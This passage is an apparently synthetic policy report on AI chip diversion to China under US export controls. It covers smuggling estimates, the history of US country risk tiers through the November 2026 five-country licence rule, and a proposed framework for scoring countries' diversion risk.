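# Assessing countries as sources of AI chip diversion: criteria for export-control risk tiers

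## What AI chip diversion is and why regulators sort countries by it

AI chip diversion is the movement of advanced AI processors to a buyer, place or use that their export authorisation does not allow. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under United States export controls, or a server containing such processors. Companies use these chips to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want, including the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the newer B200. The chips usually travel inside large, heavy servers, and a common H100 server holds eight of them.

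An export control is a legal limit on what may leave a country and who may receive it. The rules for AI chips come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces them. Its main instrument is the licence requirement, which allows an export only with the regulator's prior approval. BIS first applied one to AI chips in October 2022. The original rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its peak operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, reached 4.8 × 10¹⁵ (Grunewald and Aird, *AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and BIS tightened the rules a year later.

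US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Either can require a US licence. For example, a Singaporean company needs US government approval to sell an H100 server to a buyer in Shanghai, even though neither party is American.

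### Why China is the main barred destination

The official reason for restricting these chips is military. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses them to speed up military decision-making, improve autonomous military systems such as those for radar and signals jamming, and refine the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot lawfully get the chips either. China matters most because its AI companies want so many of the chips and have few good substitutes. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a count of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China, only two of which were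 trained on Chinese chips.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change covers only exports from the United States. Reexports to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so shipping an H200 to China from Malaysia can be illegal even when shipping the same chip from California would be lawful.

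Diversion can also occur without a chip reaching China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that the licence requirement also applies to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are. For example, a sale to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Jakarta has needed a licence since November 2023.

Chinese companies can also use AI chips without smuggling them, by renting chips that stay in a data centre abroad and accessing them over a network. This was generally legal until BIS began requiring licences for large rentals in November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The smuggling estimates below exclude rented chips.

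### From an approved sale to a barred buyer

A diversion might begin when a company in a third country that may lawfully import AI chips orders fifty servers containing 400 of them. Such a diversion has two stages, procurement and transport, and the country's features matter differently at each.

The procurement stage begins with a buyer that looks legitimate. It may be a shell company, which does no real business, or a front company, which serves real customers but exists mainly for another purpose. Grunewald and Aird expected shell companies to place small orders with many distributors, and front companies to be working cloud providers that buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, which vet buyers more strictly than distributors do.

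An order for 400 AI chips is routine in a country with dozens of large data centres, but it should prompt questions in a country with none. For this reason, Grunewald and Aird put local demand for AI chips first among the features that make a country useful to smugglers for procuring chips, ahead of weak rule of law, a government that is neutral or leans towards China, and a large Chinese-speaking population. (They included language because it helps smugglers operate and recruit, not because they thought Chinese speakers were more likely to smuggle.) The warning signs that BIS gives exporters also concern demand. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for its order.

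After the servers arrive, BIS can make an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported items are where the buyer said they would be and are used as declared. BIS can also check before the sale that the buyer is genuine. The host government can help or hinder these checks. China delayed many of them in the 2000s, and Grunewald and Aird expected similar trouble in countries with closer ties to China than to the West, though they were unsure.

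In the next stage, transport, the servers leave for China without a licence. This reexport is illegal even if the original import was lawful. Grunewald and Aird rank the features differently for this stage. They put busy cargo airports and container ports first and large electronics exports to China second, because one more pallet of computer equipment attracts little attention among thousands. Political alignment is third, and the rule of law drops to fourth. The rankings reflect the two researchers' judgement, made before much evidence existed.

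The two stages can happen in different countries. Smugglers can use transshipment, which means sending goods through one country on the way to another, often without clearing customs in the first. A source told The Economist that the goods often go through several jurisdictions and front companies (*How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*). A country can therefore be a poor place to buy 400 chips but a very good place to move them, or the reverse.

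Smugglers face much less risk once the chips are in China, because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there. The third country is usually the last place where anyone has both the power and a reason to stop the shipment.

### How many chips

Nobody has a count. There are three main public estimates, and at first sight they are wildly apart.

| Source | What the figure covers | Middle estimate | Range |
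|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), 2023 | Forecast for 2025, if smugglers attempted large-scale smuggling | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
| Grunewald and Fist, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Juniewicz, for Epoch AI, 2026 | Total smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |

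The IAPS figure is a forecast of how many chips smugglers could move if they tried for large quantities and governments took no new measures to stop them. With almost no cases to learn from, Grunewald and Aird sketched two schemes, one using many shell companies (1,500 chips) and one using a few cloud-provider fronts (14,000). They then widened the range and factored in their general sense that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from afar. They put the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled in 2025 at only about 20%.

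Grunewald and Fist's CNAS estimate of 140,000 diverted chips comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. They had reports of diversion from six news outlets, including single orders worth more than $100 million, and found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock those sellers advertised implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

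*Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz 2026), the latest of the three, estimates the same quantity in two ways. Juniewicz first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. She discounted this total for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, she multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Her combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

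The estimates differ partly because they use different units. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of an H100, so one B200 counts as more than two. Counting individual chips, Juniewicz estimates 169,000 for 2024, close to the CNAS figure, and 280,000 for 2025. The 2025 estimate is still about fifty times IAPS's 2023 forecast and above the top of its range. Smugglers did attempt to operate at large scale, and their incentives grew when Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, just after the forecast came out, and again in April 2025, when it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China.

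The agreement between CNAS and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because Juniewicz took the resale model's figures for sellers and volumes largely from CNAS. The diversion side of her estimate is more independent, but two cases, neither proven in court, supply about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one of them, Grunewald reports, Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of the missing chips. Juniewicz's model allows for the possibility that no chips were diverted in that case. The detection rate is a larger source of uncertainty. She uses 25% as her middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The estimate is eight times higher at 10% than at 80%.

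Other evidence supports a large number better than a small one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is at least 750,000 to a million chips, though the total may include most of another year's smuggling. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) could trace only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade records from 2023 to 2025. It considers its findings almost certainly too low, and the alleged cases alone run to billions of dollars. Hundreds of thousands of chips is a reasonable working estimate, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

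### Few inspectors, many buyers

These totals describe what reached China. A regulator has to act earlier, at the sale or in the third country, and has very few people to do it. In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. In 2021 its officers worldwide made about 1,000 end-use checks in 49 countries, covering all types of controlled goods. When Grunewald and Aird wrote, the officer in Singapore was also responsible for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

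BIS targets some companies directly through blacklists such as its Entity List, but investigators can need years to expose a shell company, and its owners can register another in days. Smugglers can also move to a new country, but one with enough data centres to hide a large order and enough cargo to hide a large shipment is harder to replace than a shell company. BIS can therefore sort countries into risk tiers, groups that face the same licensing treatment because their diversion risk seems similar. This lets it require prior approval where it expects the most diversion and send its few inspectors there.

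The latest sorting came in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The one officer in Singapore covered four of these five countries.

A licence requirement for a country applies to every buyer there, and most of them are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the chips bound for a country were diverted. The requirement would still cover the other nine-tenths, whose buyers had done nothing wrong. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) estimates that the application form takes only 29.7 minutes to complete. That estimate excludes the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal, which matter much more to a company with a half-built data centre and a loan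 to repay. It also excludes the time spent gathering supporting evidence. BIS already advises exporters to ask new customers about their ownership, get written assurances from the data centre and preferably visit it.

The burden is also uneven. The November 2026 requirement exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence to import the same server that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. Governments notice such differences in treatment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and US allies were already protesting against the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 plan to sort all countries into three tiers, when BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

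## How governments have sorted countries so far, and on what grounds

The United States sorted countries for export control long before AI chips existed. Three of its older schemes are relevant to diversion, and two of those set out what makes a country a likely source of it. The current rule for AI chips includes much less explanation for its choices.

### Three schemes before AI chips

In October 1995 the Clinton administration divided the world into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, which can be used to design nuclear weapons. It measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and gave each tier its own limit, above which an exporter needed a licence.

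| Tier | Main members | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, most of South-East Asia, parts of central Europe, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, the Middle East, the former Soviet Union | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
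| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales effectively barred |

In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, listed six criteria behind the tiers: weapons programmes that concerned the US government, membership of non-proliferation and export-control agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls, overall relations with the United States, UN sanctions, and the country's licensing history. Diversion risk counted only as part of the third criterion. The tiers mostly sorted countries by what they might do with a computer themselves, rather than by whether the computer would stay in the country.

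Tier 3 relied on exporters to tell military buyers from civilian ones, which soon caused problems. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded the next year. It required exporters to notify the government before shipping faster machines to Tier 3 countries, and required officials to check the machines after delivery. Ordinary computers also kept exceeding the performance limits, and by January 2001 the government had raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS and merged the top two tiers.

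BIS came closer to the present problem in February 2007, when it asked for comments in a Federal Register notice on a new "Country Group C" of "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The group would cover places that goods passed through on their way to destinations of greater concern. BIS suggested judging countries by the volume of goods in transit, the adequacy of their export controls, their record of failing to stop diversion, and their willingness to help the United States intercept shipments. Exporters to a listed country would have faced tighter licensing.

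BIS never created the group. Many traders thought the United Arab Emirates was the main target, and the country passed an export-control law later that year, so the threat alone may have had some effect.

Congress revived the idea, and the name, in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010. The Director of National Intelligence would report which governments seemed to be allowing sensitive goods to pass through their countries to Iran. The President would then designate a country as a Destination of Diversion Concern if its government allowed "substantial diversion". Four factors determined what was substantial: how much was being diverted, how inadequate the country's export controls were, whether its government was unwilling or unable to control the diversion, and whether it was unwilling or unable to help the United States stop shipments.

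Exporting the sensitive goods to a designated country required a licence, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it. The President could delay this requirement for a year if the country's government was strengthening its controls, and could lift the designation once it had done so. This is the most complete design of the three, with published criteria, a set penalty, a grace period and a way for countries to be removed. No president has designated a country under it. A likely reason is that designating a country amounted to publicly accusing its government of allowing smuggling to Iran, and some of the obvious candidates were American partners.

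### From China to older lists of suspect countries

The first AI chip controls were aimed at China and did not need tiers. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences, on military grounds, to send AI chips or computers containing them to China. It created a new product category for each, as K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) describes.

Diversion risk first became a ground for extending the chip controls in January 2023, when BIS applied them to Macau, a Chinese territory that US export rules treat separately from the mainland. BIS did so partly because goods sent to Macau might be moved on to the mainland, a reason it repeated in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

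In October 2023, BIS greatly extended its licence requirements through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which applied them to countries on three existing lists: Country Groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargo). It left out a few close partners on these lists, such as Israel. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, the requirements were meant to reach countries where there was a risk that chips would be diverted to China or that Chinese companies would use local data centres.

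In practice, this created two tiers of licensing. BIS presumed it would refuse applications for D:5 countries and approve those for countries only in D:1 or D:4, where the requirement mainly gave it a chance to review the buyer before the chips shipped. Exporters to all other countries needed no license unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another D:5 country.

These lists already existed, and none was designed to find chip smugglers. D:1 consists largely of former and present communist states, and D:4 of countries, many of them in the Middle East, whose missile programmes concerned the US government. Neither reflects how many servers a country imports or how much cargo passes through its ports. Laos is in D:1, so exporters needed a licence to send even one AI chip there. Singapore, Malaysia, India and Brazil were in none of the three groups. In 2024, a smuggler would therefore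 have faced fewer obstacles in those four countries than in Laos. They also had more data centres, so a large order would have attracted less attention there.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration replaced the borrowed lists with the AI Diffusion Rule, a system designed for AI chips. The rule required a licence for exports to every country, then relaxed that requirement according to each country's tier.

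The top tier had 18 members besides the United States: ten EU countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could import almost freely. The D:5 countries and Macau made up the bottom tier and remained effectively barred. Every other country was in the middle tier, where BIS would generally approve licences until the country reached a cap.

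BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the 2022 rule's measure of peak speed times bit length, with speed counted in trillions of operations per second. An H100 scores about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, and dividing one figure by the other gives the 50,000 H100-equivalents usually quoted. There were four ways around the cap:

- Small orders, of roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, did not count towards it, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.
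- A company based in the top tier could become a Universal Validated End User, a buyer that BIS had approved in advance, and build data centres in the middle tier. It could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.
- A company based in the middle tier could apply for a national version of the same status. CSIS notes that both came with significant oversight and security requirements.
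- A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

The last of these made the tiers a bargaining tool as well as a safeguard, because it gave middle-tier governments an incentive to tighten their own controls that the 2023 lists had not.

BIS described the top tier as countries whose governments had taken steps against the diversion of advanced technology. CSIS reads the tiers more simply, as a ranking of countries by their relationship with the United States. The tier assignments fit the CSIS reading better. All five example countries fell into the middle tier with the same cap, although Singapore is a major global trading hub and Laos has hardly any large data centres. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same allocation as Laos, with fewer than eight million. Tiers based on diversion risk would have separated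 at least some of the five.

The small-order exception was also a weakness. It covered more than 200 eight-chip servers per buyer per year, which would have suited the shell-company scheme that Grunewald and Aird sketched in 2023.

The objections at the time were mostly about status and sales. The European Commission protested on the day BIS published the rule because it split the EU, putting Germany and France in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the middle one. The split was insulting, and it was also awkward to enforce because goods move between EU countries without customs checks. A smuggler who could buy freely in Germany did not need to buy in Poland, so the cap on Poland did little, and Polish companies had good reason to resent it.

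American companies objected on commercial grounds. Nvidia called the rule "misguided". In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that customers in capped countries could not count on American supply and would turn to China. That danger was modest in the short run, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet even domestic demand and most capped countries had no prospect of installing 50,000 H100s by 2027. The cap mattered to a handful with large data-centre plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. But a government planning for 2035 might reasonably care more about being capped at all than about the size of the cap.

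The Trump administration sided with the objectors. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was an objection to the tiers themselves, whatever the criteria.

The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce it. BIS planned to rescind it formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), but did so seven weeks late. In the meantime, companies could not easily tell which of the older rules still applied. For example, BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies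 was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The five countries of November 2026

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft rule that would have required licences for exports to Malaysia and Thailand, which officials suspected smugglers were using. BIS did not issue it. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 listed both countries, along with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster explains, restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

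The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips. BIS made the change to follow Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

The licence requirement covers sales within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur with a warehouse of H100 servers therefore needs BIS's approval to sell them to a company across the street. The requirement applied from the day of publication, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. (Some early news reports gave a 90-day delay, but that period belongs to a separate control on data centres that already serve Chinese companies remotely.)

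American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier operating environment, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google exempt and local operators waiting for permission. The exemption makes some sense as a way to allocate limited inspectors, because BIS can punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one. But it relies on a company's American headquarters knowing what its local staff and customers are doing.

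The exempt sales require monthly reports of the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties involved, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026). If BIS reviews these reports, it will have a running record of where American-owned companies have put their chips in these countries.

Foreign governments have no such exemption. Queiroz cites a Brazilian state supercomputer project that has a budget of about one billion reais and may need thousands of AI chips. The country requirement applies to public and private buyers alike, so Brazil's science ministry could still have to wait for the US government after choosing a supplier and securing the money.

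Being on the list also affects a country's chip designers, for reasons that have little to do with smuggling. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are restricted AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that face a licence requirement. A designer in Singapore therefore has a harder time showing that its chips are not restricted than the same designer would in India, because BIS worries about servers leaving Singapore.

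### Why these five?

The summary of the BIS rule refers to a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, while the body refers to an "unacceptable" one. The first standard compares a country with others, so some countries will always be above normal however little smuggling there is. The second requires a judgement about how much diversion the United States will tolerate, and the five countries could all pass or all fail it.

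Neither phrase comes with evidence about the particular countries. According to Queiroz, the official justification is a concern that buyers are passing controlled equipment to sensitive companies and countries without permission, but the rule identifies no Brazilian company or case. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) likewise found no country-by-country account of the evidence. The government may well have classified intelligence that it does not want to publish, but outsiders can only infer the grounds from which countries it chose.

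The reason the rule covers the four South-East Asian countries is fairly easy to infer. The rule followed a public scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. The rule does not name Megaspeed as a reason, but Garekar describes the aim as cracking down on companies like it.

Brazil is harder to explain because it is far from the known smuggling routes. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is TikTok's planned large data centre, which is under construction at the port of Pecém in the country's north-east. If that is right, the concern is at least partly about Chinese use of chips that stay in Brazil. But that would be an odd reason for a country-wide requirement. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, so exporters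 already needed a licence to sell it AI chips in Brazil or anywhere else. The new requirement would add something only if a Brazilian company bought the chips and let ByteDance use them, and a separate control in the same rule covers that case.

Political distance from the United States does not explain the list either, since Thailand is a U.S. treaty ally and Singapore is a close security partner. This is the list's clearest departure from the AI Diffusion Rule, which reserved its best treatment for friendly countries.

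The five governments had little chance to contest any of this beforehand, because the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, but the requirement is already in force. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The release does not mention the five countries.

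More countries could follow. The Secretary of Commerce can add one after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so the State Department, which would have to deal with the offended government, need not be asked. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
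- new licence requirements for AI chips
- a lower status in the US export-control system
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved

Import restrictions go well beyond export control. For a country like Thailand, which sells the United States large quantities of electronics, they could cost far more than any delay in getting AI chips. The phrase "tolerate evasion" is close to the test in the 2010 Iran law, which a country met only if its government allowed substantial diversion. Both depend on a government's conduct, whereas the five-country list is based on risk, which can exist even when the government is not at fault.

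### The grounds compared

The table shows which of the five indicators scored in later sections are named or implied in each system. "Named" means that the government gave the indicator as a criterion, and "implied" means that it follows from the wording or from the countries chosen. Local demand for the goods is not a named criterion in any system, although Grunewald and Aird put it first among the features that help smugglers obtain chips. Trade volume appears only in the 2007 proposal, which BIS abandoned.

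| System | Direct evidence of diversion | Demand for chips | Trade volumes | Enforcement strength | Geopolitical alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tiers, 1995 | Implied (licensing history) | No | No | Named | Named |
| Country Group C, proposed 2007 | Named | No | Named (goods in transit) | Named | Implied (help with interception) |
| Destinations of Diversion Concern, 2010 | Named (amount diverted) | No | No | Named | Implied (help with interception) |
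| Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Implied |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | No (one cap for all) | No | Named | Implied |
| Five-country list, 2026 | Implied | No | No | Implied (threat over tolerated evasion) | Only for companies (US parent) |

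## Deciding what the score measures and what it is for

The November 2026 list is based on each country's "risk of diversion", which can cover three different events. Suppose a Beijing company wants to use 1,000 H100s. A Malaysian front company could buy them and ship them to Shenzhen. The Beijing company's own subsidiary in Malaysia could buy them and run them there. Or the Beijing company could rent them from a Malaysian data centre that bought them lawfully. The Beijing company gets much the same computing power in all three cases, but the chips leave Malaysia only in the first.

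### Smuggled, bought abroad or rented

US law began to cover these events at different times. Grunewald and Aird left purchases by Chinese companies abroad out of their October 2023 smuggling estimate because such purchases were legal. Their example was Alibaba filling a data centre in Indonesia with H100s. On 17 November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

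Renting stayed outside the controls for three more years. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. A data centre can also need a licence if it takes on such a customer after buying its chips. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user.

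"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers a single data centre or several linked ones, which share work and data as if they were one. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that rents 500 H100s to a Beijing company supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If a linked data centre in Jakarta rents the same company another 500, the total is 15.8 million and the control applies. It would apply in the same way to two linked data centres in Norway.

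A single country score cannot cover all three events, because different features of a country make each one easier. A smuggler benefits from a busy port and a weak customs service. A Chinese company buying through a subsidiary needs neither, since the chips stay in the country, but it benefits if the country lets companies hide their owners. A company that wants to rent chips needs large data centres with cheap power and good network connections. Norway has plenty of hydropower and a well-run government, so it could be a poor place to smuggle from but an attractive place to rent, and an average of the two scores would misstate both risks. The remedies also differ. More customs inspections in Malaysia, for example, would not prevent the misuse of chips that stay in a data centre there.

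The country scores in the following sections therefore cover only the physical movement of chips to a barred destination. BIS already has worldwide rules for subsidiaries and rentals, and those rules depend on who the customer is. One drawback of this choice is that reported cases often mix physical movement with the other two. A company may keep some of its chips, rent out others and ship the rest to China, and only the last group should count towards the score.

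### Diversion rate and diverted volume

Even for smuggling alone, "high risk" can mean that a large share of a country's chips go missing or that a large number do. The two can point to different countries, as in this invented example:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips imported in a year | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Diversion rate | 2% | 30% |
| Diverted volume | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Chips licensed per diverted chip | 50 | 3.3 |
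| Rank by diversion rate | Second | First |
| Rank by diverted volume | First | Second |

If BIS required a licence for every chip, the requirement would cover 49 legitimately used chips for each diverted one in A, and only two or three in B. By that measure, the requirement is much better targeted in B, but A is the source of nearly three-quarters of the diverted chips.

Inspectors face the same choice. Suppose that every order is for 500 chips and that smugglers divert whole orders. A then has 400 orders, of which eight are diverted, and B has ten, of which three are diverted. An office with time to investigate 40 orders should start with all ten from B, which would catch three diverted orders. If it picks the other 30 at random from A, it will catch 0.6 of a diverted order on average and miss about seven of the eight. Inspectors can use the diversion rate to decide where an hour of checking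 will catch the most diverted orders, and the diverted volume to see which country accounts for most of the diverted chips. To make much difference to China's supply, the office has to catch diverted orders in A, so it needs a way to pick out suspicious ones there.

The scores here estimate volume, meaning roughly how many chips smugglers could be expected to move through a country in the next year if the rules stayed the same. They measure volume because the controls are meant to limit how much computing power China gets, and because the diversion rate can be a misleading measure of danger. If Amazon opened a data centre in B and imported 50,000 chips for it, B's diversion rate would fall from 30% to under 3%, but just as many chips would reach China. Smuggling might even get easier, since large orders would no longer look strange.

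The rate is still useful when BIS decides how to treat a country. In A, a licence requirement with exemptions for well-known buyers might make sense, because nearly all the trade is legitimate. In B, a requirement without exemptions would inconvenience few legitimate buyers.

A country's score helps BIS decide where to require licences and station inspectors, but it cannot show that a particular buyer is a smuggler. A high score also does not mean that the government is complicit, since a port can be useful to smugglers simply because it is busy.

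### Two stages and five indicators

For each of 16 countries, Grunewald and Aird judged separately how feasible it would be to buy AI chips there secretly and to ship them from there to China. They counted a country as an important potential route if one stage was clearly feasible and the other was at least possibly feasible. Ten countries met this test, including six in South-East Asia (Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines). The other four were India, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

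Kazakhstan and Pakistan failed because the chips would be hard to get there, although both countries border China and shipping from either looked feasible. Grunewald and Aird gave more weight to procurement in general, because so few companies make advanced AI chips and a smuggler has to get past one of them or its distributors.

Their test assumes that smugglers buy and ship from the same country, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Smugglers can split the stages between, say, Malaysia and Laos, so a scoring scheme should keep track of the stage that each indicator describes:

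| Indicator | Procurement stage | Transport stage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence of diversion | Companies there have bought chips that later went missing | Investigators have traced or seized smuggled chips on the way out |
| Demand for chips | A large order looks normal | Little effect |
| Trade volumes | Little effect | A pallet of servers is hard to notice among other exports to China |
| Enforcement strength | Officials find shell companies and allow end-use checks | Customs officers have the law and the staff to stop a shipment |
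| Geopolitical alignment | The government helps the United States investigate a buyer | The government is willing to stop goods bound for China |

Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 4. A 0 means the indicator adds no risk, 1 a little, 2 a moderate amount, 3 a considerable amount and 4 a large amount. For demand, a country would get 0 if an order for 400 chips would be very unusual for any distributor there, and 4 if distributors receive such orders every week. A higher score always means more risk, so a country with excellent customs enforcement gets a low score for enforcement.

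These scores are rankings, so a 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2, and adding them up is a problem. A missing figure should not count as a 0, because a country that withholds data would then look safe. If a country publishes no customs data, a range such as 1 to 3 is a fairer score.

Five countries serve as examples. Singapore is a rich city-state with one of the world's busiest ports, and many technology companies run their Asian business from there. Malaysia has been building data centres very quickly, especially in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. India has a huge software industry and a long-running border dispute with China. Brazil is far from China but trades heavily with it. Laos is small, poor and landlocked, and shares a border with China.

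| Country | Buying chips secretly (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) | Shipping them to China (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) | Country-based US licence requirement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Feasible | Feasible | Yes, except for US-owned buyers |
| Malaysia | Feasible | Feasible | Yes, except for US-owned buyers |
| India | Feasible | Maybe | No |
| Brazil | Maybe | Maybe | Yes, except for US-owned buyers |
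| Laos | Not feasible | Maybe | Yes |

Grunewald and Aird, who described their ratings as rough guesses, thought chips were easier to buy secretly in India than in Brazil. But Brazil, not India, now faces a licence requirement. Scoring both countries on the same indicators could show whether the evidence since 2023 justifies this difference.

### Is a country the right thing to score?

Scoring by country is crude, because a university and a shell company in the same country get the same score, and smugglers can respond to a high score by moving to a neighbouring country. But it is practical, because an exporter knows the declared destination of every order, and BIS can compare countries' ports, data centres and customs services without first finding out who is behind each buyer.

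Nuclear inspectors have learned to look at whole countries too. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to rely heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme around 1990. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the agency then began tailoring its inspections to a broad range of information about each state. This supports judging countries as well as facilities, but it doesn't show that the country should be the only unit. There are three serious alternatives for AI chips.

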